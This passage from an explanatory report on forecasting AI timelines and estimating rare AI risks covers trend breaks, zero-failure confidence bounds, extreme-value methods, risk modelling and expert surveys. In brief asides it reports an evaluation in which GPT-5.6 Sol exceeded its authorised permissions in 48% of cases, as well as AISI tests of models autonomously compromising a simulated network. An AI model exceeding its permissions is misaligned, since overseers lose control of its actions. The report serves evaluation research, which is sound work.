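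The next revision, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the forecasts earlier instead. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. A later update by the group moved the dates slightly earlier again. Lifland guesses that, among considerations outside the calculation, the two men disagree most because of "a pure vibes-level difference" about how soon coding systems will reach that milestone.

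Kwa tried to avoid having to assume a shape for the time-horizon trend in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He pointed out that changing only the input that controls whether doublings get easier could move the AI Futures Model's predicted date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. His own model has eight inputs instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. It assumes that the share of AI research that AI systems can do follows an S-curve as "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) grows.

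The shape of Kwa's S-curve is also uncertain, because its steepness is an educated guess. Within his range, going from 50% automation to 99% takes between a 1,000-fold and a 240-million-fold increase in effective compute. He assumes that software efficiency currently grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, or 13-fold together. If that rate stayed constant, the increase would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years.

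The full calculation, in which these rates change, gives a median of 2032 for 99% automation. Kwa plots 40 simulated paths instead of giving an interval, and most of them reach 99% by the early to mid-2030s. He spent about 15 hours on the project and doesn't put much weight on the exact date. He also doubts that anyone can test the calculation on past data, because AI systems did very little AI research before 2025.

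Kwa nevertheless expects any reasonable timeline model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. The trend would flatten in either case, and a planner who wants an unconditional forecast still has to estimate how likely these cases are.

### When the trend breaks

Smooth curves also leave out sudden changes of slope. One example comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly an AI system predicts text after the first stage of its training (lower is better). In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave the loss of 13 of the company's systems on a sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a system at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics.

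In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight segments to these figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 takes four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one.

A forecaster at the end of 2025 would have been very unlikely to include this change in her interval. A 95% interval around the old slope would have reached the new one only if the standard error had been about 0.068 a year, three times the old slope. With an error that large, she couldn't have told whether the loss was falling at all, and Fieller's method would have given her no latest date for reaching any lower level. She could get a useful interval only by wrongly assuming that the old trend would continue.

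The break also makes the next forecast difficult. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Reaching that range from 0.76 would take five to six months at the new rate, or 2.7 to 3.6 years at the old one. The newer segment covers less than a year, and Cotra and colleagues placed the break after seeing the data. An interval that treats February 2026 as a known turning point and the new slope as permanent would therefore be too narrow.

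Which rate to use depends on why the loss fell faster, and the same 13 numbers fit two explanations. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research and computing power all at once. If so, the fast rate should end when that backlog runs out. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and a smaller part to automation, but says that AI systems contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest ones. If that contribution keeps growing, the fast rate could continue or increase.

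There is a similar dispute about Anthropic. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimated the company was improving its systems about twice as fast by October 2026 as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training systems to reason at length, and Anthropic may have had the same one-off speed-up later. METR had access to internal evidence that the published report leaves out, so outsiders can't easily judge which explanation is right.

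A break in one measure may not appear in another. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet METR's 50% horizon rose about sixtyfold just from GPT-4 to GPT-5, mostly because of improvements in later stages of training, which the loss doesn't capture. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes the same limitation while publishing Anthropic's loss curve. The research group Epoch AI, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found one in three of them. A single straight line was the best fit for the fourth.

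Forecasters can allow for breaks by giving the trend some chance of changing slope each year, an option Kokotajlo has raised. If that chance were one in four, a trend would have an 18% chance of lasting six years unchanged. Simulated paths with such breaks would spread out much faster than the uncertainty interval around a single curve. Forecasters would still have to guess how often breaks happen and how large they are from only a few past cases.

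## Estimating the chance of events not yet seen

Forecasters have a few past breaks in trends to learn from, but no past catastrophes caused by AI, and many lesser failures never appear in testing. Tests that find no failures still provide evidence. If an evaluator runs 300 tests and nothing goes wrong, the failure rate is probably not high, because a high rate would almost certainly have produced a failure. Estimating how high the rate could still be is harder, as is judging whether that estimate will hold once millions of people use the system or its developer replaces it.

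### Zero failures in *n* tests

The usual ± formula, called a Wald interval, does not work when no failures have been observed, because it gives 0% ± 0%. It has the same problem with a perfect score.

In 2025 METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real programming tasks and reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand. None was good enough for the project to accept without substantial extra work. The original graph in METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave a confidence interval of [0, 0] for the success rate. Taken literally, that interval means that 15 failures prove a system can never succeed. METR replaced the graph on 13 August and listed the interval as an error in the changelog.

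An exact bound takes only a few lines of algebra. Let *p* be the chance of the event in each test. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no events in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The evaluator finds the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If the true rate were higher than this *p*, she would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one event, so *p* is a one-sided 95% confidence bound. For METR's 15 solutions, it is 18%.

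The bound has a simple approximation when *n* is large. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The equation then becomes −*np* ≈ −3, or *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean tests, the rule gives a bound of 1%, compared with the exact bound of 0.99%.

A Bayesian upper bound on the failure rate depends on the prior, even in a case as simple as 300 tests with no failures. If every rate from 0% to 100% is treated as equally likely beforehand, there is a 95% posterior probability that the rate is below 0.99%, the same figure as the exact bound. With the Jeffreys prior, a common default that favours rates near 0% and 100%, the bound is 0.64%. If the true rate were 0.8%, about 9% of evaluators who ran 300 tests would see no failures, and the Jeffreys bound would be too low for all of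 them.

Neither rate is reassuring for a widely used product, because over ten million uses, 1% would produce about 100,000 events and 0.64% would produce 64,000. The evaluator would need about 30 million tests with no events to lower the bound to one event in ten million uses.

A reported rate of 0% is hard to interpret without the number of tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether an AI system given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. This is clearly a large improvement, but how high GPT-6 Astra's true rate could still be depends on the number of cases. The 95% upper bound would be 14% with 20 cases and 0.1% with 3,000.

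### Tests that resemble each other

The exact bound assumes that every test is a fresh chance for something to go wrong. Suppose the 300 tests are really 30 scenarios, each with ten slightly different wordings. If an AI system handles one wording safely, it will probably handle the other nine safely too, so they provide little new evidence. A rough formula for the effective number of tests is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

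where *m* is the number of tests per scenario and ρ is the correlation between results within a scenario. With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 tests are worth about 55, and the bound rises from 1% to 5.3%. If the ten wordings always give the same result, only the 30 scenarios count, and the bound is 9.5%.

The evaluator can't estimate this correlation from a record with no failures, because all the results are the same. She has to use an estimate from tests that did produce failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at METR's tasks agree far more often than independent attempts would, which is a reason not to assume the correlation is small.

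Failures can also come in streaks, for example when a system stays in a bad state. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adds a second unknown to the calculation, the probability that a run fails if the previous run failed. If that probability were 90%, streaks of failures would last ten runs on average. In that case, a simple calculation with the two unknowns gives a bound of about 9% on the failure rate after 300 clean runs.

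Clean records from real use are also less reliable because people may not notice or report failures. If they report one failure in ten, a million uses without a report give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3 in 100,000, ten times the bound under perfect reporting. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn against treating missing data as an absence of harm. They point out that incident counts depend on how often people report incidents, how much they use the systems and how often each use causes harm.

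A search by Mengesha and colleagues shows how unstable such counts can be. They searched a public database for conversations in which AI systems encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, with one case each, and 12 for 2025. Some of the 2025 entries covered many people, so the estimated number of cases for that year was between 10,014 and 110,025. They recommend giving no estimate when the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom.

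### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller tests

An evaluator can get more information from test queries than a pass or fail. An AI system's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a query that it refuses 99 times might get a harmful answer on the hundredth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a given query produces a given behaviour its "elicitation probability". Even when no test produces the behaviour, some queries have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the pattern among the highest ones can indicate what to expect from a much larger number of queries.

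The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). If the scores have a Gumbel-type upper tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a nearly straight line as that score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher ones.

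Suppose an evaluator measures 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is 0.1%, and the tenth highest is 0.01%. Their negative natural logarithms are 6.9 and 9.2, so going from the top hundredth of queries to the top thousandth multiplies the logarithm by 0.75. If the line continues, every further tenfold increase in queries does the same:

| Number of queries | −ln *p* for the worst query | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
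|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 5% |

Queries other than the worst one also contribute to risk. If 100,000 people each send one query with a 1-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of them gets such an answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this aggregate risk and the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level.

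Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they tested the method on Claude systems. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they generated 100,000 queries asking for instructions. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these tests they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers.

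The extreme-value forecasts of the worst query, which fit a line to the ten highest scores, were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was wrong by a factor of about 250. The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the two figures for this method cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average error was still less than two percentage points.

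For safety, the direction of an error matters as much as its size. The extreme-value method underestimated 34% of the time, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time. Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a chosen level were much better, off by a factor of six or seven on average. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. The average error for the worst query in that test was only about 1.5-fold, but this was still 17 percentage points.

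These results depend on several favourable conditions. The test queries and the later queries came from the same source, while real attackers change their approach when one fails. A line fitted to ten points is also sensitive to which queries are in the sample, and those ten may not be far enough into the tail for the theory to apply. The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, whereas going from 1,000 queries to ten million is a ten-thousandfold increase. The researchers expect the method to work at that scale. They list uncertainty estimates as future work, so for now a developer gets a single figure without an interval.

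### Starting from the most pessimistic prior

Safety engineers had to estimate risk from few or no failures long before large language models existed. Software that shuts down a nuclear reactor should never fail in testing, so its assessors have only test records with no failures. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that with few or no failures, the estimate is very sensitive to the details of the prior, and that invented details "risk dangerously unsound reasoning".

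In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the part of the prior that she can defend, so she does not have to invent the rest. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with her statement gives the least confidence in the system.

Suppose she is 70% sure, from the way developers built a system, that its failure rate is no more than 1 in 10,000. She then sees 300 clean tests and wants to know how confident she can be that the rate is at most 1%. The most pessimistic prior puts the whole 70% at exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst rate her statement allows. It puts the other 30% just above 1%, because among the rates that would make her claim false, that one is the most likely to survive 300 tests. A rate of 1 in 10,000 gives a clean record 97% of the time, and a rate of 1% does so 4.9% of the time. Her confidence is therefore at least

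(0.7 × 0.97) / (0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.049) ≈ 98%.

For the stricter claim that the rate is at most 0.1%, the same tests raise her confidence only from 70% to 75%. She would need about 3,000 clean tests to reach 97%.

The method used a different pessimistic prior for each of these claims, so the results are lower limits on her confidence and don't describe a single set of beliefs. They also depend on her starting confidence of 70%. If she had started at 30%, the 98% would be 89%. If she couldn't defend any starting confidence, the method would give her none however many tests she ran, because the prior could then lie entirely above 1%, and no test results would move it below that.

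Early work on the method dealt with systems that must never fail, but self-driving cars fail occasionally. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to records with a few failures. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", a further development by Bishop and colleagues in which an operator starts with a small deployment and each period of safe use justifies a larger one.

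With the same 70% belief, after 300 clean tests there is at least a 95% chance that the next 100 uses will also be clean. After 3,000 clean uses, the chance is at least 98.6%. The early uses carry the most risk, so there should be few of them. This approach suits failures that people can survive and learn from, but a catastrophic first failure would come too late to be useful.

### A new system starts a new record

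An assessor might get her starting belief from earlier, similar systems. For AI this is risky because successive systems can behave very differently.

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest simulated company network, and a system solves it by compromising the network without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. But Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI had disabled the systems' safeguards, and a setup error gave the Astra systems more initial access than AISI had intended.

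The exact bound also applies when every run succeeds. Eleven successes in 11 runs put GPT-6 Astra's success rate under these conditions above 76%, with 95% confidence. If GPT-5.6 Sol had made 12 attempts, all unsuccessful, the bound would have put its rate below 22%. Both bounds can be correct, but Sol's could not have been used to predict Astra's result. AISI had predicted that no AI system released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

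Between the same two systems, OpenAI's measure of exceeding permission moved in the opposite direction, falling from 48% to 0%. GPT-6.2 Astra needs its own measurement, because that 0% result doesn't carry over to it either.

Running more tests on the old system would not have helped much in predicting the next one, because each earlier system counts as roughly one trial, however many times evaluators tested it. If ten systems in a row had all been safe in some respect, the 95% upper bound on the share of unsafe systems would be 26%. Even this bound assumes that the next system is a random draw from the same population, although developers are trying to make it more capable.

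Partial progress can give some warning. On an easier AISI network with 32 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 never reached the end in about ten runs, but it completed 16 steps on average. Counting only completions would not have distinguished it from a system that failed at the first step. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview then became the first system to finish, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average.

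### Multiplying uncertain steps

Testing directly for very rare events takes too long to be practical. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that US aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through flight testing alone would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Engineers instead break an accident into steps, estimate the probability of each step and combine the results.

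SaferAI, the organisation behind that paper, has tried this for cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected damage per year in nine scenarios, such as ransomware attacks on small businesses:

risk = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

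They divide each attack into up to 14 types of step, such as getting into the network or gaining higher privileges, and assume the attacker must succeed at all of them. Experts, or AI systems imitating experts, then estimate how each factor changes when attackers have an AI system that can solve tasks of a given difficulty on two benchmarks.

Multiplying the average success rates of the steps is a mistake because it treats the steps as unrelated. Suppose an attack has five steps, and half of all attackers are skilled. Skilled attackers succeed at each step 90% of the time and unskilled ones 10% of the time, so each step's average is 50%. Multiplying the averages gives 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The true figure is about 30%, because a skilled attacker who gets through the first step usually gets through the rest. Murray and colleagues avoid this error by asking for the chance of each step given success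 at the one before.

A second kind of dependence affects the uncertainty in the estimates. If the errors in the four factors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors will partly cancel. But someone who overestimates how much AI helps attackers will probably overestimate several factors. In the following invented example, the best estimates multiply to $100 million a year, and each factor has a 95% range from a third of its best estimate to three times it. The errors follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale.

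| Correlation between the errors | 95% range for annual damage | Expected annual damage | Chance of more than $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $11 million to $900 million | $190 million | 2% |
| 0.5 | $3 million to $3.2 billion | $480 million | 10% |
| 1 | $1.2 million to $8.1 billion | $1.2 billion | 15% |

If the errors are correlated, assuming they are independent makes the range far too narrow. It also makes the estimate of expected damage too low, because several high factors multiply into very large losses, while several low ones can only reduce the damage towards zero.

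Murray and colleagues allow for some of this correlation. Each simulated draw takes all its factors from the same expert, so an expert who gives high figures throughout produces some very high totals. Mixing experts' estimates within a draw would have averaged these out. But the uncertainties within one expert's answers are linked only through the benchmark scores, so if an expert is unsure whether all of her figures are too low, the simulation will understate the uncertainty in her total.

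Safeguards raise the same problem. If two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, only 1 request in 10,000 gets past both. If half of the requests that get past the first filter also get past the second, 1 in 200 gets through, which is 50 times as many. Murray and colleagues' methodology paper describes a related difficulty with "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe. High confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every supporting claim. Ten independent claims with 99% confidence each give only about 90% confidence that all ten are true, and simple methods of combining confidence levels often assume that the claims are independent, which is hard to justify.

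The SaferAI results are illustrative, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. In the ransomware scenario, human experts and AI systems imitating them sometimes gave estimates of how much AI would increase the risk that differed more than tenfold. The calculation also assumes that attackers have full access to the AI system's abilities, so estimating the risk from a system with strong safeguards would require another uncertain factor.

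Damage per attack is probably the hardest factor to estimate, because a few disasters may account for most of the total. Organisations often keep breaches private, and one attack can spread across connected systems, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). Murray and colleagues asked experts for ranges around the average damage, but acknowledge that experts find it hard to allow for extreme cases. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 successful attacks cost $100,000 and one costs $1 billion. The true average is $1.1 million. An analyst with records of 300 attacks would have a 74% chance of seeing no billion-dollar case. If so, she would estimate the average at $100,000, and her data would show no variation to suggest that anything was missing.

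## Ranges from expert judgement, and how they have fared

Analysts ask experts how bad the rarest disasters could be when there are too few records to show it. They also ask experts when AI might cross capability thresholds, and even the models that forecast these dates rely on guessed inputs. An expert may answer with a probability, a date or a range, and the form of the question can change the answer by decades.

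### Ways of asking for a date

A forecaster's beliefs about a crossing date form a curve that gives the probability that some AI system will have crossed the threshold by each future year. Researchers usually ask for three points on this curve. They either name the years, such as 10, 20 and 50 years from now, and ask for the probabilities, or name the probabilities, usually 10%, 50% and 90%, and ask for the years. Both formats describe the same curve, so they should lead to the same dates.

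Experts give different dates depending on how the question is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey by the research group AI Impacts that asked when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The survey gave half of the respondents a set of years and asked how likely this was by each one, and their answers put the 50% date 34 years away. It gave the other half the probabilities and asked for the years, which put the date 17 years away. Earlier rounds of the survey had shown the same effect. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

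Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, which statisticians often use for waiting times, to turn each respondent's three points into a full curve. Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance of a crossing within 10 years, 19% within 20 and 41% within 50. One gamma curve passes through all three points, and it reaches 50% after 66 years. The respondent gave no estimate beyond year 50, so the 66-year figure comes from the choice of curve. Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so it can't describe someone who thinks the crossing may never happen. Grace and colleagues then averaged all the respondents' curves. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

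Forecasters can also give a range directly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks. Some were experts, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" as 2060, with a "90% confidence interval" of 2035 to 2120. More than 30 people each named the years by which they saw a 5% and a 95% chance of advanced AI, and the ends of the range are the medians of their answers. The range expresses belief, as a credible interval does, but nobody wrote down a prior or a statistical model. It isn't a confidence interval in Neyman's sense, because no sampling procedure with a known coverage produced it.

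Other questions ask experts to predict what a group of people will think. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with 339 experts. It gave them scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each one as the closest match to reality. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress. The institute first reported such answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised this. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress, and that most of the others would choose slow progress, would answer 23% even if she thought rapid progress had no chance of being the panel's main choice. The institute then changed its wording.

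The same critique describes an even larger effect in an earlier study by the institute. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. It was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw some examples of rare events. People who think a risk is "very small" may write 1% or 5% because those are the smallest percentages they normally use. Neither median can be checked against a known answer, but small probabilities from surveys that asked for percentages call for great caution.

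### Every task and every occupation

The AI Impacts survey also shows how much a date can depend on the definition of the threshold. The survey, conducted in autumn 2023, covered 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Of these, 1,714 forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047.

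The forecast from 774 respondents for "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, did not reach a 50% chance until 2116. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence, meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply, reached 50% in 2047, 69 years earlier. These forecasts are inconsistent because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The same inconsistency appears at a 10% chance, which the forecasts reached in 2027 for every task and 2037 for every occupation.

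Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. Both questions were about when the technology would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, but respondents may have overlooked this when answering about occupations. They may also have assumed that occupations, but not tasks, involve physical work. The question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and about which job would be among the last to be automated. Thinking first about the job that is hardest to automate could easily make full automation seem further away.

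The gap has appeared in every round of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first round, in which 352 researchers gave a 50% chance of full automation within 122 years.

| Survey taken in | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
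| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2023 survey is still widely quoted, but the newest round dates from December 2024, and AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that about 10% of the invited researchers replied and that 1,580 responses were analysed. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts drew its sample. The answers were also about 21 months old when they came out, a long time given that METR's time horizons double about every four months.

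### Checks that any set of answers must pass

Forecasts that each look reasonable can still be incoherent as a set. Three checks can reveal many of these problems before the outcomes are known.

**Cumulative probabilities never fall.** A forecaster who gives a later date a lower probability than an earlier one is open to a Dutch book. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which it defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. It also asked for the chance of such growth by 2100, without the AI label. Hadshar reports these medians:

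| Group | Growth above 15% by 2070 | Growth above 15% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.75% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts | 15% | 5% |

All three groups failed the check, the AI experts by the widest margin. Taking medians can't have caused this, because a group's median can be lower for the later date only if someone in the group gave that date a lower probability than the earlier one. So some people in each group must have given incoherent answers, assuming the same people answered both questions. The words "transformative AI" probably made fast growth easier to imagine.

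**A harder threshold can't be crossed before an easier one that it contains.** Answers to the AI Impacts survey failed this check. The same rule applies to harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes how LEAP asked in 2026 for the chance of a catastrophe, from any cause, that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and for the chance of one on that scale caused directly by AI. The second event is part of the first, so it can't be more probable.

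**Conditional and overall probabilities agree.** If B is a scenario and A is an outcome, then

P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B).

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

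The 18% for the speed-up in the scenario presumably belongs with the superforecasters' 8% overall, not with the 20%. Someone who gives 20% overall and 18% in the scenario must think the speed-up more likely if AI systems do not get that good at research, which is a stranger view. Someone who gives 8% overall and 18% in the scenario only has to give the scenario itself a probability of at most 8/18, or 44%, since otherwise the scenario alone would contribute more than 8%.

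A group's median forecasts can be inconsistent with each other even when every member's forecasts are consistent. Suppose A can happen only if B does, so the chance of A should equal the chance of B multiplied by the chance of A if B happens. One forecaster gives B a 10% chance and A a 90% chance if B happens, so her overall figure for A is 9%. Another gives 90% and 10%, which also makes 9%. A third gives 50% for each, which makes 25%. The medians are 50% for B, 50% for A if B happens, and 9% for A overall, but the first two imply 25% for A. Analysts should therefore check each person's answers for consistency before combining them.

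### What a range around a probability can mean

People often want a range for a risk level, as they get for dates. In the December 2024 survey, researchers estimated the chance that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was about 18%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. Someone might summarise these estimates as "10% (1% to 25%)".

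That range shows how much researchers disagree. It doesn't imply that the right answer has a 50% chance of being between 1% and 25%, because researchers could all be wrong in the same direction. A confidence interval for the average answer would be much narrower. If the survey's 1,489 answers to this question have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for their average is about one point either way. A reader could learn from it what researchers as a group believe, but not how likely extinction is. The interval around the average date was narrower in the 2023 survey than in 2022, and Grace and colleagues warn that this was because more people answered, not because they agreed more.

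A single forecaster can also attach a range to her own probability, such as "10%, with a 90% range of 2% to 25%". For a failure rate per use, this range has a clear meaning, because the rate is an unknown long-run frequency and more tests could show whether it was in her range. A catastrophe that can happen only once has no such frequency, so neither outcome would show whether the "true" probability had been between 2% and 25%.

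Her range can still describe how far she expects to change her mind. Suppose she thinks another month of study would move her estimate to either 2% or 25%. To be coherent, her current estimate must be the average of those two figures, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. An estimate of 10% therefore means she gives the move to 25% a probability of about 35%. If she thought both moves equally likely, her estimate should already be 13.5%. A wide range of this kind suggests that more study would be worthwhile, which readers couldn't tell from the 10% figure alone.

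The average probability is all that matters for a single bet, but the range also matters when several events depend on the same unknown. If two safeguards fail independently, each with a known probability of 10%, both fail 1% of the time. If their shared failure rate is instead equally likely to be 2% or 18%, each still has a 10% chance of failing, but the chance that both fail is 1.6%.

### Scoring a range

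The simplest test of a forecaster's ranges is coverage, the share of them that contain the true answer, but uninformative ranges can pass it. A forecaster could get about 80% coverage by giving a range from now to the year 3000 for eight questions out of ten and an absurd range for the other two.

The interval score also takes width into account. For a range from *l* to *u* with a stated probability of 1 − α, it is

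score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × miss,

where the miss is the distance from the truth to the nearer end of the range, or zero if the range contains the truth. Lower scores are better. For 80% ranges, α is 0.2, so each year of miss costs as much as ten years of width.

Suppose two forecasters each give an 80% range for when AI will cross a given capability threshold. One range runs from the start of 2028 to the start of 2030, and the other from the start of 2027 to the start of 2035.

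| Crossing at the start of | Score of the narrow forecast | Score of the wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2 | 8 |
| 2031 | 2 + 10 × 1 = 12 | 8 |
| 2033 | 2 + 10 × 3 = 32 | 8 |
| 2037 | 2 + 10 × 7 = 72 | 8 + 10 × 2 = 28 |

The narrow forecast scores better if it contains the date or misses it by less than about seven months. Over many questions, a forecaster whose two-year ranges contain the date only 75% of the time, and otherwise miss it by an average of two years, would average 2 + 0.25 × 20 = 7. She would beat someone whose eight-year ranges always contain the date, who would average 8.

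The factor 2/α gives forecasters a reason to report their ranges honestly. Moving the upper end of an 80% range one day later adds a day of width, but it saves ten days of penalty if the truth lies beyond that end. The move therefore improves the expected score only if the chance of a later crossing is above 10%. The same is true at the lower end, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by leaving exactly 10% of her probability on each side of the range.

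Nobody can calculate this score for the date a threshold is crossed until the crossing happens. For long-range questions, the 2022 tournament instead used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives them a reason to take the question seriously, but a group can agree closely and still be wrong. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among the AI experts, who numbered only nine, grew by 35%.

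### The record on AI progress

Experts and superforecasters ended the tournament 14 years apart on advanced AI, with median dates of 2046 and 2060 respectively. The question required a single system that could reliably pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, answer questions across many expert fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a particular Atari game within 100 hours of play. Superforecasters had the better general forecasting record, but they earned it on questions that resolved within a few years, and there is little evidence that such skill carries over to technical questions decades ahead.

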